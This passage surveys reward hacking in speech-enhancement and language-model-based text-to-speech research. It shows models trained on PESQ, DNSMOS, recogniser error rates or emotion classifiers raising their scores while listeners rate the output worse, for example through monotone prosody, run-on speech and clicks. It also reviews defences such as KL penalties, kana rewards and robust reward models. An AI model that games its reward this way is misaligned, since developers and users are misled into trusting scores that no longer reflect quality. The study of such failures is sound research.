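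In a further experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues used no network. They adjusted the individual audio samples of six noisy recordings for 25,000 steps to raise the torch-pesq score, keeping the first and last few hundred samples fixed to prevent clicks. The torch-pesq score rose from 1.89 to 4.40 and real PESQ from 1.91 to 3.76, but POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and the results contained louder noise than the originals. The clean recording would have received a perfect score, so the optimiser could in principle have arrived at it, but it reached high scores in a different way. In some recordings, real PESQ eventually fell while the torch-pesq score was still improving, so the optimiser was by then exploiting differences between real PESQ and torch-pesq.

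### PESQ as a small added loss

One objection is that nobody trains a practical system on PESQ alone. The developers of torch-pesq advise against it and suggest adding an SI-SDR term, as *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) does. If the other terms keep the output close to the clean recording, a small PESQ term might improve how it sounds without letting the model exploit the metric.

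De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested this on two recent systems. The first, SB-SGMSE+, is a diffusion model, which turns noisy speech into clean speech in a series of small steps. Its loss is

squared error + α · (absolute error of the waveform) − α_P · PESQ,

and the team compared three published versions with α_P set to 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024), in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*, had introduced these models and reported "improved perceptual quality" on the strength of automatic metrics, without a listening test. Two of the three also worked on the 2026 experiment.

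For the second system, SEMamba, a separate network learns to predict the PESQ of the system's outputs. SEMamba trains to make that prediction as high as possible, instead of using the PESQ formula as a loss. The team trained SEMamba once with the predicted-PESQ term and once without it.

They tested both systems on VoiceBank-DEMAND, which matches the training data, and on EARS-WHAM, a harder set that neither system had trained on. The results for SB-SGMSE+ also include scores from two more held-out evaluators, SCOREQ and DistillMOS, both networks that predict human ratings.

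| Test set | PESQ weight | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | POLQA | SCOREQ | DistillMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | none | 2.91 | 19.43 | 4.32 | 4.34 | 3.90 |
| | moderate | 3.56 | 13.21 | 4.40 | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| | high | 3.73 | 7.70 | 4.22 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| EARS-WHAM | none | 1.85 | 12.67 | 2.98 | 3.12 | 4.16 |
| | moderate | 2.26 | 7.90 | 3.13 | 3.17 | 4.11 |
| | high | 2.32 | 3.23 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 3.79 |

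At the high weight, SI-SDR on VoiceBank-DEMAND is lower than the 8.44 dB of the unprocessed recordings. SI-SDR doesn't model hearing, so this does not prove that the speech sounds worse. The moderate weight looks like a good compromise, since POLQA and SCOREQ both rise slightly on both test sets. The rise in POLQA is weak evidence because its method resembles PESQ's, but SCOREQ was trained on human ratings.

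For SEMamba, the extra term made little difference on VoiceBank-DEMAND, where PESQ rose from 3.35 to 3.42. On EARS-WHAM, most metrics got worse, including PESQ itself, which fell from 2.21 to 2.16. The network that predicts PESQ was trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, and its predictions were less accurate on EARS-WHAM.

Twelve audio experts then compared pairs of recordings in a soundproofed booth and chose the one that sounded better overall, without knowing which models had produced them. Each expert judged 48 pairs, plus eight for practice and attention checks. The team converted the choices among the three versions of SB-SGMSE+ into Bradley–Terry strengths. These are the exponentials of the scores r in the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled to add up to one. The version without PESQ had a strength of 0.534, the moderate version 0.371 and the high version 0.095. A model's chance of winning a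 comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths, so the version without PESQ would beat the moderate one 59% of the time and the high one 85%.

Listeners also preferred SEMamba without the PESQ term. A binomial test for SEMamba alone gave p = .030, so a preference this strong would be fairly unlikely if they had chosen at random. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, listeners chose SB-SGMSE+ without PESQ about as often as the moderate version, and the same was true of the two versions of SEMamba. On EARS-WHAM, the win rates of the models without PESQ were about 15 percentage points higher. A moderate PESQ term therefore did little harm on familiar data, but it did not produce speech that listeners liked better overall in either system.

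### Composite metrics that mostly repeat PESQ

Researchers in this field rarely report PESQ alone. They often add three composite metrics, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which estimate how listeners would rate speech distortion, background intrusiveness and overall quality. These metrics go back to *Evaluation of objective measures for speech enhancement* (Hu and Loizou, 2006), which compared automatic measures with listeners' ratings on these three dimensions. Each composite is a weighted sum of simpler measures, including PESQ, with weights fitted to such ratings.

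The weights do not show how much each measure matters, because the measures have different ranges. A measure with a large weight has little influence if it hardly varies between recordings. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues therefore calculated how much of each composite's variance came from each measure, using the noisy recordings and all the models' outputs.

| Composite | PESQ | Second ingredient | Spectral slope distance |
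|---|---|---|---|
| CSIG (speech distortion) | 59.2% | log-likelihood ratio, 40.2% | 0.7% |
| CBAK | 69.0% | segmental signal-to-noise ratio, 30.3% | 0.8% |
| COVL (overall quality) | 91.1% | log-likelihood ratio, 8.6% | 0.4% |

Training on PESQ therefore tends to raise all three composites as well, so a table of all four scores provides little more evidence than one score would. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, COVL rose from 3.53 for the version of SB-SGMSE+ trained without PESQ to 4.33 for the version with the high PESQ weight, although listeners strongly preferred the first. CBAK rose from 3.64 to 3.73 even though the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, its other main component, fell from 10.18 to 5.53 dB.

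This weakens some earlier claims. Kim and colleagues trained on a combination of signal-to-distortion ratio and PESQ, and took high CSIG, CBAK and COVL scores as a sign that their method generalised to metrics outside the loss, but all three scores are calculated partly from PESQ. The exact shares would differ somewhat with other recordings and models.

### Quality predictors learned from human ratings

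A result from the CHiME-7 speech enhancement challenge suggests that DNSMOS, a network trained on listeners' ratings, is no harder to exploit than PESQ, an old formula for telephone lines. Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, report that the entry with the best DNSMOS had trained on DNSMOS directly, and that it scored lowest of the entries that went on to the listening test.

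Close and colleagues built their own speech quality predictor, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with human ratings on three test sets. They trained enhancement networks on a mixture of this predictor's score and a conventional comparison with the clean spectrum. When they trained with the predictor's score alone, the output was meaningless noise with an SI-SDR of −29.68 dB. The predictor still scored it at 0.88 on a scale up to 1, higher than the 0.67 it gave clean speech.

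As Close and colleagues gave the predictor more weight, a speech-like sound became more prominent in the first half second of the output, where the recordings often have a short silence. This sound was in neither the speech nor the noise. They suggest that the predictor had learned to associate this kind of sound with high ratings, and that the enhancement network then learned to exploit the association. Giving the conventional comparison a weight of just 10% prevented the complete collapse but did not remove the sound.

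A predicted rating can also rise without an audible change in the sound. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who pushed DNSMOS to chosen values by adding a signal more than 30 dB quieter than the recording. Listeners could not tell the altered recordings from the originals. Klement and colleagues used a similar technique on their own entry to another challenge and raised its DNSMOS from 2.83 to 4.18 without changing its task-specific metrics.

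Reinforcement learning can produce the same failure. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) trained a model that removes noise by generating speech tokens. One version used DNSMOS as its only reward. Listeners preferred it to a baseline trained only on examples in 37% of comparisons, and its Elo rating was 1335 against the baseline's 1476. A version rewarded only for a low word error rate reached 1541, and one that combined both rewards with a second quality predictor reached 1571.

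## Speech synthesis trained on transcription accuracy

In many current text-to-speech systems, a language model generates a sequence of speech tokens and further networks convert them into sound. Given a few seconds of a person's voice, these systems can usually read new text in that voice, which researchers call zero-shot voice cloning. Developers often train these models further with a reward based on a speech recogniser's error rate.

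### Why developers reward accurate transcripts

Text-to-speech models make mistakes that human readers rarely make. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that CosyVoice 2, an open model from Alibaba, mispronounced characters, skipped and repeated words, lapsed into gibberish partway through a sentence, and produced fluent speech that did not match the text. On difficult Chinese texts with many repetitions and tongue twisters, its character error rate was 13.7% with plain random sampling and 8.2% with its default sampling method. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) targets such texts by deliberately repeating words, phrases and clauses in the training data, and combines rewards for low word error rate and high speaker similarity.

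Scoring speech with a recogniser also takes few resources. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) needed only 4,000 sentences of text and Whisper, a publicly available recogniser, for the GRPO training in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) describes a reward that takes even fewer resources, which a recogniser computes from the speech tokens before any audio is generated.

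### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript does not record prosody. Recognisers are insensitive even to misplaced pauses, so Liu, Fang and colleagues had people check some of the outputs by ear. CER is also a coarse signal for a model that is already good. Liu, Hu and colleagues analysed about 8,000 outputs and found that most had no transcription errors. If every output in a GRPO group has a perfect transcript, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

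They therefore combined CER with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the intended text, which is low when the recogniser assigns that text a high probability. Two outputs with perfect transcripts can still differ in NLL, so training continues to favour the one the recogniser transcribes with more confidence.

A reward that measures transcription accuracy but not prosody favours flatter readings if expressive speech is harder to transcribe. Results in *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggest that it is. On Expresso, a collection of recordings in eight speaking styles, the human recordings had a WER of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for CosyVoice 2's imitations of them. On Alibaba's own expressive recordings, the figures were 9.0% and 7.8%. Du and colleagues attribute this to the recogniser's bias towards standard pronunciation over emotional speech. CosyVoice 3 imitated the Expresso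 styles more closely than CosyVoice 2 did, but had a higher WER of more than 13%. On Alibaba's recordings, however, its imitations were closer and also had a lower WER than CosyVoice 2's.

### The Korean call-centre voice

Shin and colleagues built their Korean voice model from Llasa-1B, an open model that had a character error rate of 10.45% on their Korean test sentences. Further training on Korean speech reduced the rate to 2.90%. The last 18 hours of that speech came from one woman's side of conversations with customers, so the model learned a natural conversational style.

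They then trained this model with GRPO. The reward turns each measurement into a number between 0 and 1 and combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean:

U_CER = 1 − tanh(τ_c · CER)

U_NLL = exp(−NLL / τ_ℓ)

reward = 1 / (0.6/U_CER + 0.4/U_NLL)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so U_CER is 1 for a perfect transcript and approaches 0 as errors accumulate. The constants τ_c and τ_ℓ set how fast U_CER and U_NLL fall. Shin and colleagues tuned these constants but did not report their values. Liu, Hu and colleagues, whose reward has the same form and weights, set both to 3. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. If U_CER is 1 and U_NLL is 0.2, the reward is 0.38, whereas an ordinary weighted average would be 0.68.

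With τ_c = 3, the starting model's CER of 2.90% corresponds to a U_CER of 0.91, so there was little accuracy left to gain. Training nevertheless continued on 1.6 million text prompts. The paper does not report whether training included a KL penalty. After training, CER was 2.20%, the lowest of any system in the test, and the model's pitch varied less. Listeners compared pairs of anonymous recordings and chose the one with the more natural pitch and flow, or declared a tie.

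| System | CER (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO on CER and NLL | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |
| Supertone | 2.98 | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 4.74 | 955 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91 | 849 |

The last three are commercial services. CER is a poor predictor of their ranking too. GPT-4o-mini-tts has almost the same CER as the starting model, but its Elo rating is 301 points lower.

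### A repair that made speech run on

Shin and colleagues first tried to fix the monotone speech by adding speaker similarity to the reward, with a weight of 0.2. A recording of the target speaker captures her way of talking as well as the sound of her voice, but a speaker-recognition network reduces it to a representation designed to identify people. Similarity scores rose, but the character error rate (CER) reached 42.63% because the model often spoke the text and then failed to generate the token that ends an utterance.

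Shin and colleagues suspect partial reward hacking, but their reward formula is more consistent with unstable training, provided that the recogniser transcribed the extra sound during training as it did in the test. With τ_c = 3, an output with a CER of 100% has a U_CER of 0.005, which limits the total reward to about 0.01 however good the other scores are, so the model would have lost reward by running on. The formula also gives almost the same reward for a CER of 100% as for one of 200%, so it provides little pressure to shorten an output that has already run far past its end.

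Listeners preferred this model to the one trained on CER and NLL alone, even though its CER was nineteen times as high. At these ratings, it would win about two thirds of comparisons between the two.

### A repair with human preference pairs

The second repair replaced the automatic reward with human choices. In each of three rounds, the current model generated pairs of readings, people marked the more natural one in 200 pairs, and DPO trained the model on their choices. Each round used its starting model as the reference model.

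Only round 2 produced a higher rating than the starting model, 1190 against 1150. The paper says that Elo "rises" to 1096.5 in round 1, which is above the GRPO model's rating but below the starting model's. It also presents DPO as restoring lost prosody, although the rounds began from the starting model, whose prosody had not collapsed. The results show that training on 600 human choices did not cause a collapse like the one under GRPO. The pairs recorded naturalness but not accuracy, and CER doubled in round 1 before falling to 3.30% by round 3, still above its initial level.

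Shin and colleagues suggest that the rating peaked in round 2 because the model learned less from later pairs. That could explain why the rating stopped improving, but not why it fell by 126 points in round 3.

### How much the listening test can support

The test used 50 sentences and collected 596 votes from 27 listeners. With nine systems, that is about 17 votes per pair. The paper reports no margins of error, but a rough calculation from the vote count gives a standard error of about 40 points for the difference between two ratings. The true uncertainty is larger because the same listeners voted repeatedly on the same sentences.

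Round 2's 40-point lead over the starting model, equivalent to winning 56% of comparisons, could therefore easily be due to chance. The 396-point drop after GRPO is far too large to be due to chance. There is strong evidence that GRPO made this voice sound less natural, but only weak evidence that DPO improved it.

Shin and colleagues asked listeners about pitch and flow, the qualities that GRPO had damaged. A question about overall quality might have given a smaller gap. The accuracy gain is also less certain than it looks. Whisper both supplied the likelihoods for the reward and measured the final CER, so it was not a held-out evaluator. If the test sentences averaged 30 characters, the whole improvement would be about ten characters.

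Liu, Hu and colleagues obtained a much better result from the same kind of reward. They trained CosyVoice 2 with GRPO, and ten native speakers per language rated its naturalness before and after. Ratings rose significantly in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, with the English rating rising from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5. Korean CER fell from 8.58% to 6.16%. Adding NLL to the reward produced higher ratings than using CER alone, so the recogniser's confidence was a useful guide to naturalness at this level of optimisation.

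Several differences could explain the contrast. Shin and colleagues used 400 times as many prompts, and Liu, Hu and colleagues applied a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The base models also differed. When Liu, Hu and colleagues trained Llasa-1B, the model from which the Korean voice descends, its Chinese CER fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, but listeners noticed no significant gain in naturalness. An improvement under mild optimisation and a collapse under heavy optimisation would match the curves Gao and colleagues found for text, but nobody has measured such a curve for these voices.

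Other listening tests also show that rewarding accuracy need not make speech sound worse. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ratings stayed about level after a training stage that rewarded accuracy and similarity. Listeners preferred the outputs in *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), where the reward also included predicted audio quality.

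Another way to protect prosody is to reward a part of it that software can detect. Li, Silas and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, cite the Korean collapse as a reason for adding word emphasis to a reward for accuracy and speaker similarity. They trained only the network that sets the length of an utterance. The score from a separate emphasis detector rose from 0.67 to 0.75 out of 1, and WER on a general test fell from 4.82% to 3.30%. Listeners preferred the new emphasis in 43.7% of comparisons and the old in 30.0%, and the rest were ties. Ratings of how human the speech sounded did not change, so the gains were limited to what the reward measured.

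### Accuracy against speaker similarity in CosyVoice 3

CosyVoice 3, a widely used model, shows a much smaller divergence. Du and colleagues trained a network to recover text from speech tokens, and the reward is the log probability that this network assigns to the correct text, rather than WER itself. An approximation of random sampling lets the optimiser calculate how each weight affects the reward, much as a differentiable copy of PESQ does when training noise removal. A KL penalty limits how far the probabilities of individual tokens can move.

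The table gives error rates and speaker similarity before and after this training. Error means character error rate (CER) for Chinese and word error rate (WER) for English. WavLM and ERes2Net are two networks for measuring speaker similarity.

| Model and test set | Error (%) | Similarity (WavLM) | Similarity (ERes2Net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Chinese | 1.16 → 0.75 | 0.780 → 0.774 | 0.840 → 0.836 |
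| 0.5B, English | 2.02 → 1.76 | 0.718 → 0.695 | 0.790 → 0.783 |
| 0.5B, hard Chinese | 6.08 → 5.09 | 0.758 → 0.750 | 0.815 → 0.809 |
| 1.5B, Chinese | 1.12 → 0.71 | 0.781 → 0.775 | 0.837 → 0.836 |
| 1.5B, English | 2.21 → 1.45 | 0.720 → 0.695 | 0.789 → 0.784 |
| 1.5B, hard Chinese | 5.83 → 5.66 | 0.758 → 0.750 | 0.816 → 0.810 |

In every row, errors fell and speaker similarity fell under both WavLM and ERes2Net. The size of the similarity loss depends on the measure. For the smaller model in English, it is 0.023 under WavLM and 0.007 under ERes2Net. Du and colleagues call the change minimal and describe it as a sign of "hacking", in which the model focuses on the rewarded quantity and may neglect others. They expect that adding speaker similarity to the reward would help but might raise WER again.

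It is unknown whether people can hear the loss in similarity. Liu, Fang and colleagues cite work indicating that listeners can barely perceive differences in similarity above about 0.7, although such thresholds depend on the network that measures similarity. The listening test in the CosyVoice 3 report compares model generations and sizes, not versions before and after reward training. Scores from DNSMOS, the network that predicts listeners' ratings, did not fall on the report's hard English texts, where the smaller model's score rose from 3.92 to 3.95 while its similarity fell from 0.759 to 0.739.

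Human recordings had higher transcription error rates than the smaller CosyVoice 3 model, even before its reward training. Their character error rate was 1.26% on the Chinese test, and their word error rate was 2.14% on the English test. Noise in the recordings probably explains some of the gap. But once a model's speech is transcribed with fewer errors than human speech, a further reduction is poor evidence that the model sounds more human.

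The loss of similarity is avoidable. In *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026), a feedback-based training stage also lowered both English WER, from 1.32% to 1.27%, and similarity, from 0.745 to 0.744. A later reinforcement learning stage reduced WER to 1.08% and raised similarity to 0.766.

### Mispronunciations that spelling hides

In Japanese, the recogniser's score often fails to measure even pronunciation. Japanese writing uses kanji, characters that usually have several readings, and the context determines which is correct. For example, 今日 is normally read *kyō* ("today") but in some contexts *konnichi* ("these days"). If a voice model picks the wrong reading, a recogniser that outputs ordinary spelling may still print 今日, and CER counts no error. CER can also rise when a word is pronounced perfectly, because some words have more than one common spelling, such as 下さい and ください for *kudasai* ("please").

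In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the spelling with kana, the Japanese characters that represent sounds. They used a version of Whisper that transcribes speech into kana and compared its output with the correct reading of each sentence. They then trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter model twice with GRPO, once on ordinary CER and once on kana CER, with all other settings equal. The training texts covered 4,362 combinations of a kanji and a reading.

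The main test counts errors only in the kanji whose reading is in question. The last column gives the same count from a second kana recogniser that was not used in training.

| Model | Ordinary CER (%) | Kanji reading error (%) | Kanji reading error, held-out recogniser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.08 | 10.77 | 16.69 |
| Ordinary CER reward | 4.10 | 9.65 | 14.78 |
| Kana CER reward | 4.15 | 7.17 | 11.52 |

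Training with the ordinary reward reduced ordinary character error rate (CER) by a third but reading errors by only a tenth. Training with the kana reward reduced both by about a third. The two trained models therefore had about the same ordinary CER, although the one trained with the ordinary reward misread the target kanji considerably more often. Training also reached its best result after 4,000 steps with the kana reward, compared with 18,000 with the ordinary reward.

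Some Chinese characters also have more than one pronunciation, so *SwanVoice* (2026) bases its reward on a recogniser that outputs speech sounds and tones instead of characters.

### Speech that stops early or drags on

The kana reward measures pronunciation more accurately than the ordinary reward, but it led to a new failure when Zhu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. The average length of the model's output more than doubled within a few thousand steps. With the ordinary reward, the length changed only moderately.

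An error rate penalises longer audio only when the extra sound adds characters to the transcript, and drawn-out syllables and long silences may add none. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the kana reward had the stronger effect. Slow, well-separated syllables may be easier to transcribe sound by sound, but the experiment does not test this.

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 largely prevented the lengthening. The selected kana model's speech lasted 98.5% as long as the original model's, and speaker similarity and four automatic speech-quality scores stayed about the same. But the experiment had no human listeners, and none of these measures would reliably detect a monotone like the Korean voice's.

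Liu, Fang and colleagues encountered the reverse problem, with speech that broke off too soon. Their reward came from the voice model itself, not from a recogniser. They had found that CosyVoice 2 tends to make more transcription errors when it is uncertain about its next token, with a correlation of about 0.64, so they trained it to favour outputs that it already considered probable. They used a GFlowNet, a method that makes each output's probability proportional to its reward. The reward was

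R(y) = p(y)^(1/T),

where p(y) is the original model's probability for the whole token sequence and T is a temperature below 1. At T = 0.825, the lowest value in their main experiments, an output that was ten times as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

The form of the reward suggests why speech got shorter. A sequence's probability is the product of one factor per token, each at most 1, so long sequences tend to have very low probabilities. The original model seldom stops early because there are many ways to finish a sentence, and their probabilities add up. But each complete reading may still be less probable than a truncated one, so raising probabilities to a power above 1, which favours individually probable sequences, can favour truncated readings.

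Liu, Fang and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering T gradually from 1 and by using a learning rate that rose briefly and then declined. With a fixed learning rate, output length dropped suddenly during training. In the stable runs, CER on the hard Chinese texts fell from 13.7% to about 6.6% with plain sampling. Lower temperatures sharpened the reward further but made the outputs shorten again, so the team could not use the reward at its strongest.

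## Emotional and expressive speech trained on learned rewards

A developer who wants a voice to sound sad or delighted needs a reward that can't be computed from transcripts. The obvious choice is an emotion classifier, a network trained on labelled recordings to identify the emotion in a voice. Its score targets emotion more directly than word accuracy does, the kind of reward that left the Korean call-centre voice monotone. But the classifier is itself learned and makes mistakes, which training can exploit to raise the score.

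### Gradients from an emotion classifier

In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) trained CosyVoice 2 to express a requested emotion. Their method, differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), later lowered CosyVoice 3's error rates but slightly reduced its speaker similarity.

The DiffRO reward model reads CosyVoice 2's speech tokens instead of the finished audio. If the prompt asks for happiness, the emotion part of the reward is

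reward = log P(happy | tokens),

the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to "happy". The reward also keeps a term for accurate words.

GRPO uses only the score of each complete utterance. DiffRO calculates how a change in each token would change the score and passes that gradient back into the language model. Picking a token is an all-or-nothing choice, which has no useful gradient, so DiffRO uses an approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise g to the log probability of every candidate token and picks the highest total, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling. To compute the gradient, it replaces the winner with a mixture of all candidates, in which candidate i has the weight

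w_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ).

As the temperature τ approaches zero, the mixture approaches the single winning token. By the chain rule, a network weight's effect on the reward is its effect on the tokens multiplied by the tokens' effect on the reward. The second factor comes entirely from the reward model. If that model wrongly scores a click as a sign of anger, the gradient makes clicks more likely at the tokens where they raise the score.

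*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DiffRO, which uses a direct gradient, with GRPO on a reward for accurate transcription. DiffRO reduced the Chinese error rate from 4.28% to 3.42%, while GRPO reduced it to 3.71%. DiffRO also lost slightly more speaker similarity, which the reward did not score. Similarity fell from 77.6 to 77.0 with DiffRO and to 77.3 with GRPO. DiffRO was more stable, since GRPO's results deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps.

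Gao, Du and Zhang trained their reward model on more than 13,000 hours of speech, with emotion labels from an existing classifier, emotion2vec. They also used emotion2vec to grade the results, so the evaluator was not held out, and no listeners rated the emotional speech. According to emotion2vec, the share of Chinese sentences with the requested emotion rose from 52% to 76% for sadness and from 92% to 100% for happiness. The speech model also learned to laugh, sob and breathe audibly, and one published example has laughter in a sentence about a quiet new library. Such sounds may express the emotion well or may just be an easy way to satisfy the classifier, and classification accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

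The reward can also fail to reflect what people hear, because it scores tokens rather than audio. When Gao, Du and Zhang trained the model towards a quality score of 2 out of 5, the score predicted from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the DNSMOS score of the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. They attribute the gap to the networks that turn tokens into audio, which were trained on clean recordings and removed the noise.

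### Mouth clicks and harsh plosives

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, December 2025) reported that a DiffRO voice had learned to produce unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (consonants such as *p* and *t* that release a burst of air). The paper concludes that these sounds led the reward model to give undeservedly high scores. Wang, Gao and colleagues did not count the sounds or compare rewards with and without them, so this explanation rests on their own observation.

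The proposed remedy, robust reward policy optimization (RRPO), is DiffRO with a repaired reward model. The experiment used 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one male speaker, which people had labelled as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. Twenty native speakers rated 50 sentences from 1 to 5 for emotional expression and for naturalness, including pronunciation. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

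| Model | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Wang, Gao and colleagues write that naturalness "severely degrades" under DiffRO, but the ratings show a much weaker effect. DiffRO's interval, 3.48 to 3.74, contains CosyVoice 2's, 3.59 to 3.71. If the ratings are independent, DiffRO scores 0.04 ± 0.14 below CosyVoice 2 and 0.11 ± 0.15 below the fine-tuned model, so both drops could be due to chance. A sentence-by-sentence comparison might give a clearer result. RRPO, which was meant to repair the damage, scores 0.20 ± 0.16 above DiffRO, so there is better evidence for its benefit than for the damage.

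### Three repairs to the reward model

RRPO strengthens a single reward model, whereas some other defences combine several in an ensemble. It trains DiffRO's reward model further on the human-labelled recordings, with three changes.

Label smoothing is meant to correct overconfidence by giving the classifier a target of 92% for the labelled emotion and 2% for each of the other four, instead of 100% for the labelled emotion. RRPO also uses the classifier's loss, with the sign reversed, as the reward for the voice model. On its own, a smoothed reward is highest when the classifier is 92% sure, so the voice model gains nothing by pushing it towards complete certainty.

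Energy-adaptive mixup overlays a stretch of one recording on another and mixes their labels. The shorter and quieter the overlaid stretch, the less its label counts. This should make the classifier's predictions change gradually, so that a brief click is no longer enough to switch a prediction from sad to angry.

Adversarial training looks for the small change to the classifier's internal representation that would increase its error most. If g is the gradient of the loss, that change is

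δ = 0.5 · g / ‖g‖,

and the classifier learns to give the right answer despite it. Because the change applies to the representation and not to the audio, it need not match any sound that a voice model can make.

To check the repaired classifier, Wang, Gao and colleagues measured its accuracy on three collections of emotional speech, adding one change at a time.

| Reward model | IEMOCAP, English (%) | MER2023, Chinese (%) | ESD, Chinese (%) |
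|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 50.9 | 64.4 |
| With label smoothing | 66.8 | 51.4 | 72.8 |
| With mixup added | 69.1 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| With adversarial training added | 68.0 | 54.8 | 81.7 |

Accuracy improved on all three collections, including the English one, although the further training used only Mandarin. But the original model was trained on machine-generated labels, and the table doesn't include a model trained on the human labels without the three changes. Better labels may explain part of the gain here and in the listening test.

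Higher accuracy is also weak evidence of resistance to reward hacking, because a classifier could do well on all three collections and still label a click as anger. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) examined this problem in networks that predict speech quality. They trained a small network to alter recordings so that the predicted rating rose while at least one independent measure got worse. It succeeded on 90% of recordings against NISQA, a common predictor, but on only 6% against another, UTMOS. The predictors' accuracy did not indicate which would be easier to hack.

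Alavi and Williamson also retrained a predictor on the successful attacks. After one round, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell from 23% to 5%, but the average success rate of attacks through a different audio codec rose from 6.5% to 16%. They ran no listening test, and emotion classifiers may behave differently. The best evidence of RRPO's resistance is still its listening test, in which a voice trained against the repaired model sounded natural. That test covers one speaker and does not separate the effects of the three changes.

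### Rewards for words and for emotion

*HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, June 2026) traces the problem to the speech tokens, which carry both the words and the way a speaker says them. A change that strengthens the emotion can therefore damage the words. The paper's reward model splits the tokens into a content stream, supervised by a speech recogniser, and a style stream, supervised by emotion classifiers. Training begins with rewards for matching real recordings frame by frame, then adds rewards for the right words and the emotion of each word, and finally adds one for the emotion of the whole sentence.

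The team removed rewards in groups to find out what each one contributes, applying all the remaining rewards from the start. Word-level emotion here means agreement with the target recording on how pleasant, energetic and dominant each word sounds.

| Version | WER (%) | Word-level emotion | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 | 5.42 | 0.297 | 0.641 |
| No content rewards | 13.61 | 0.285 | 0.584 |
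| No emotion rewards | 3.80 | 0.295 | 0.637 |
| Imitation of DiffRO | 4.35 | 0.315 | 0.662 |
| HPRO | 4.02 | 0.339 | 0.672 |

Without content rewards, the recogniser got about one word in seven wrong, and both emotion scores were the lowest in the experiment. At least by these measures, the model lost clarity without gaining emotion, although Nie and colleagues present the result as a trade-off between words and emotion.

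The version trained without emotion rewards produced the clearest words, but Nie and colleagues describe its speech as severely lacking in expressiveness. Its emotion scores are almost the same as the fine-tuned model's, so this training seems not to have made the speech any flatter. The version that imitates DiffRO kept the reward for words, and its word error rate was only 0.33 percentage points higher than HPRO's. Most of the protection against garbled speech therefore came from having a reward for words, not from HPRO's more elaborate structure.

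No listeners rated these versions. In a separate test of complete systems, 18 people rated HPRO 4.17 for naturalness and 3.65 for emotion, compared with 4.09 and 3.53 for CosyVoice 2. The published margins are standard deviations of about 0.3, and there is no significance test.

Emotional expression and word accuracy can still conflict when a model is rewarded for both. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) describes a GRPO reward that combines character error rate, speaker similarity, emotion and laughter. With the loosest limits on each update, the emotion score rose from 0.695 to 0.885, but character error rate also rose slightly, from 2.13% to 2.21%, and the developers warn that loose limits invite reward hacking. The laughter reward also conflicts with transcription accuracy. Where the text contains "ha ha", the model earns the reward only if a detector finds laughter and the recogniser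 transcribes nothing, because a transcript would suggest that the voice had read "ha ha" as words.

Emotional speech may lose some clarity however a model learns it. In *Directing a speech model*, Schuhmann (2026) trained small add-on networks to imitate emotional recordings, without any reward. The add-on networks raised the score for the intended emotion but lowered the scores for genuineness, audio quality and intelligibility. All these scores came from other networks, not from listeners.

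### Emotion scores and listeners' choices

HPRO's emotion similarity score compares emotion2vec's internal representations of two recordings. Emotion2vec also supplied labels for HPRO's reward model, so the score is not a fully independent check.

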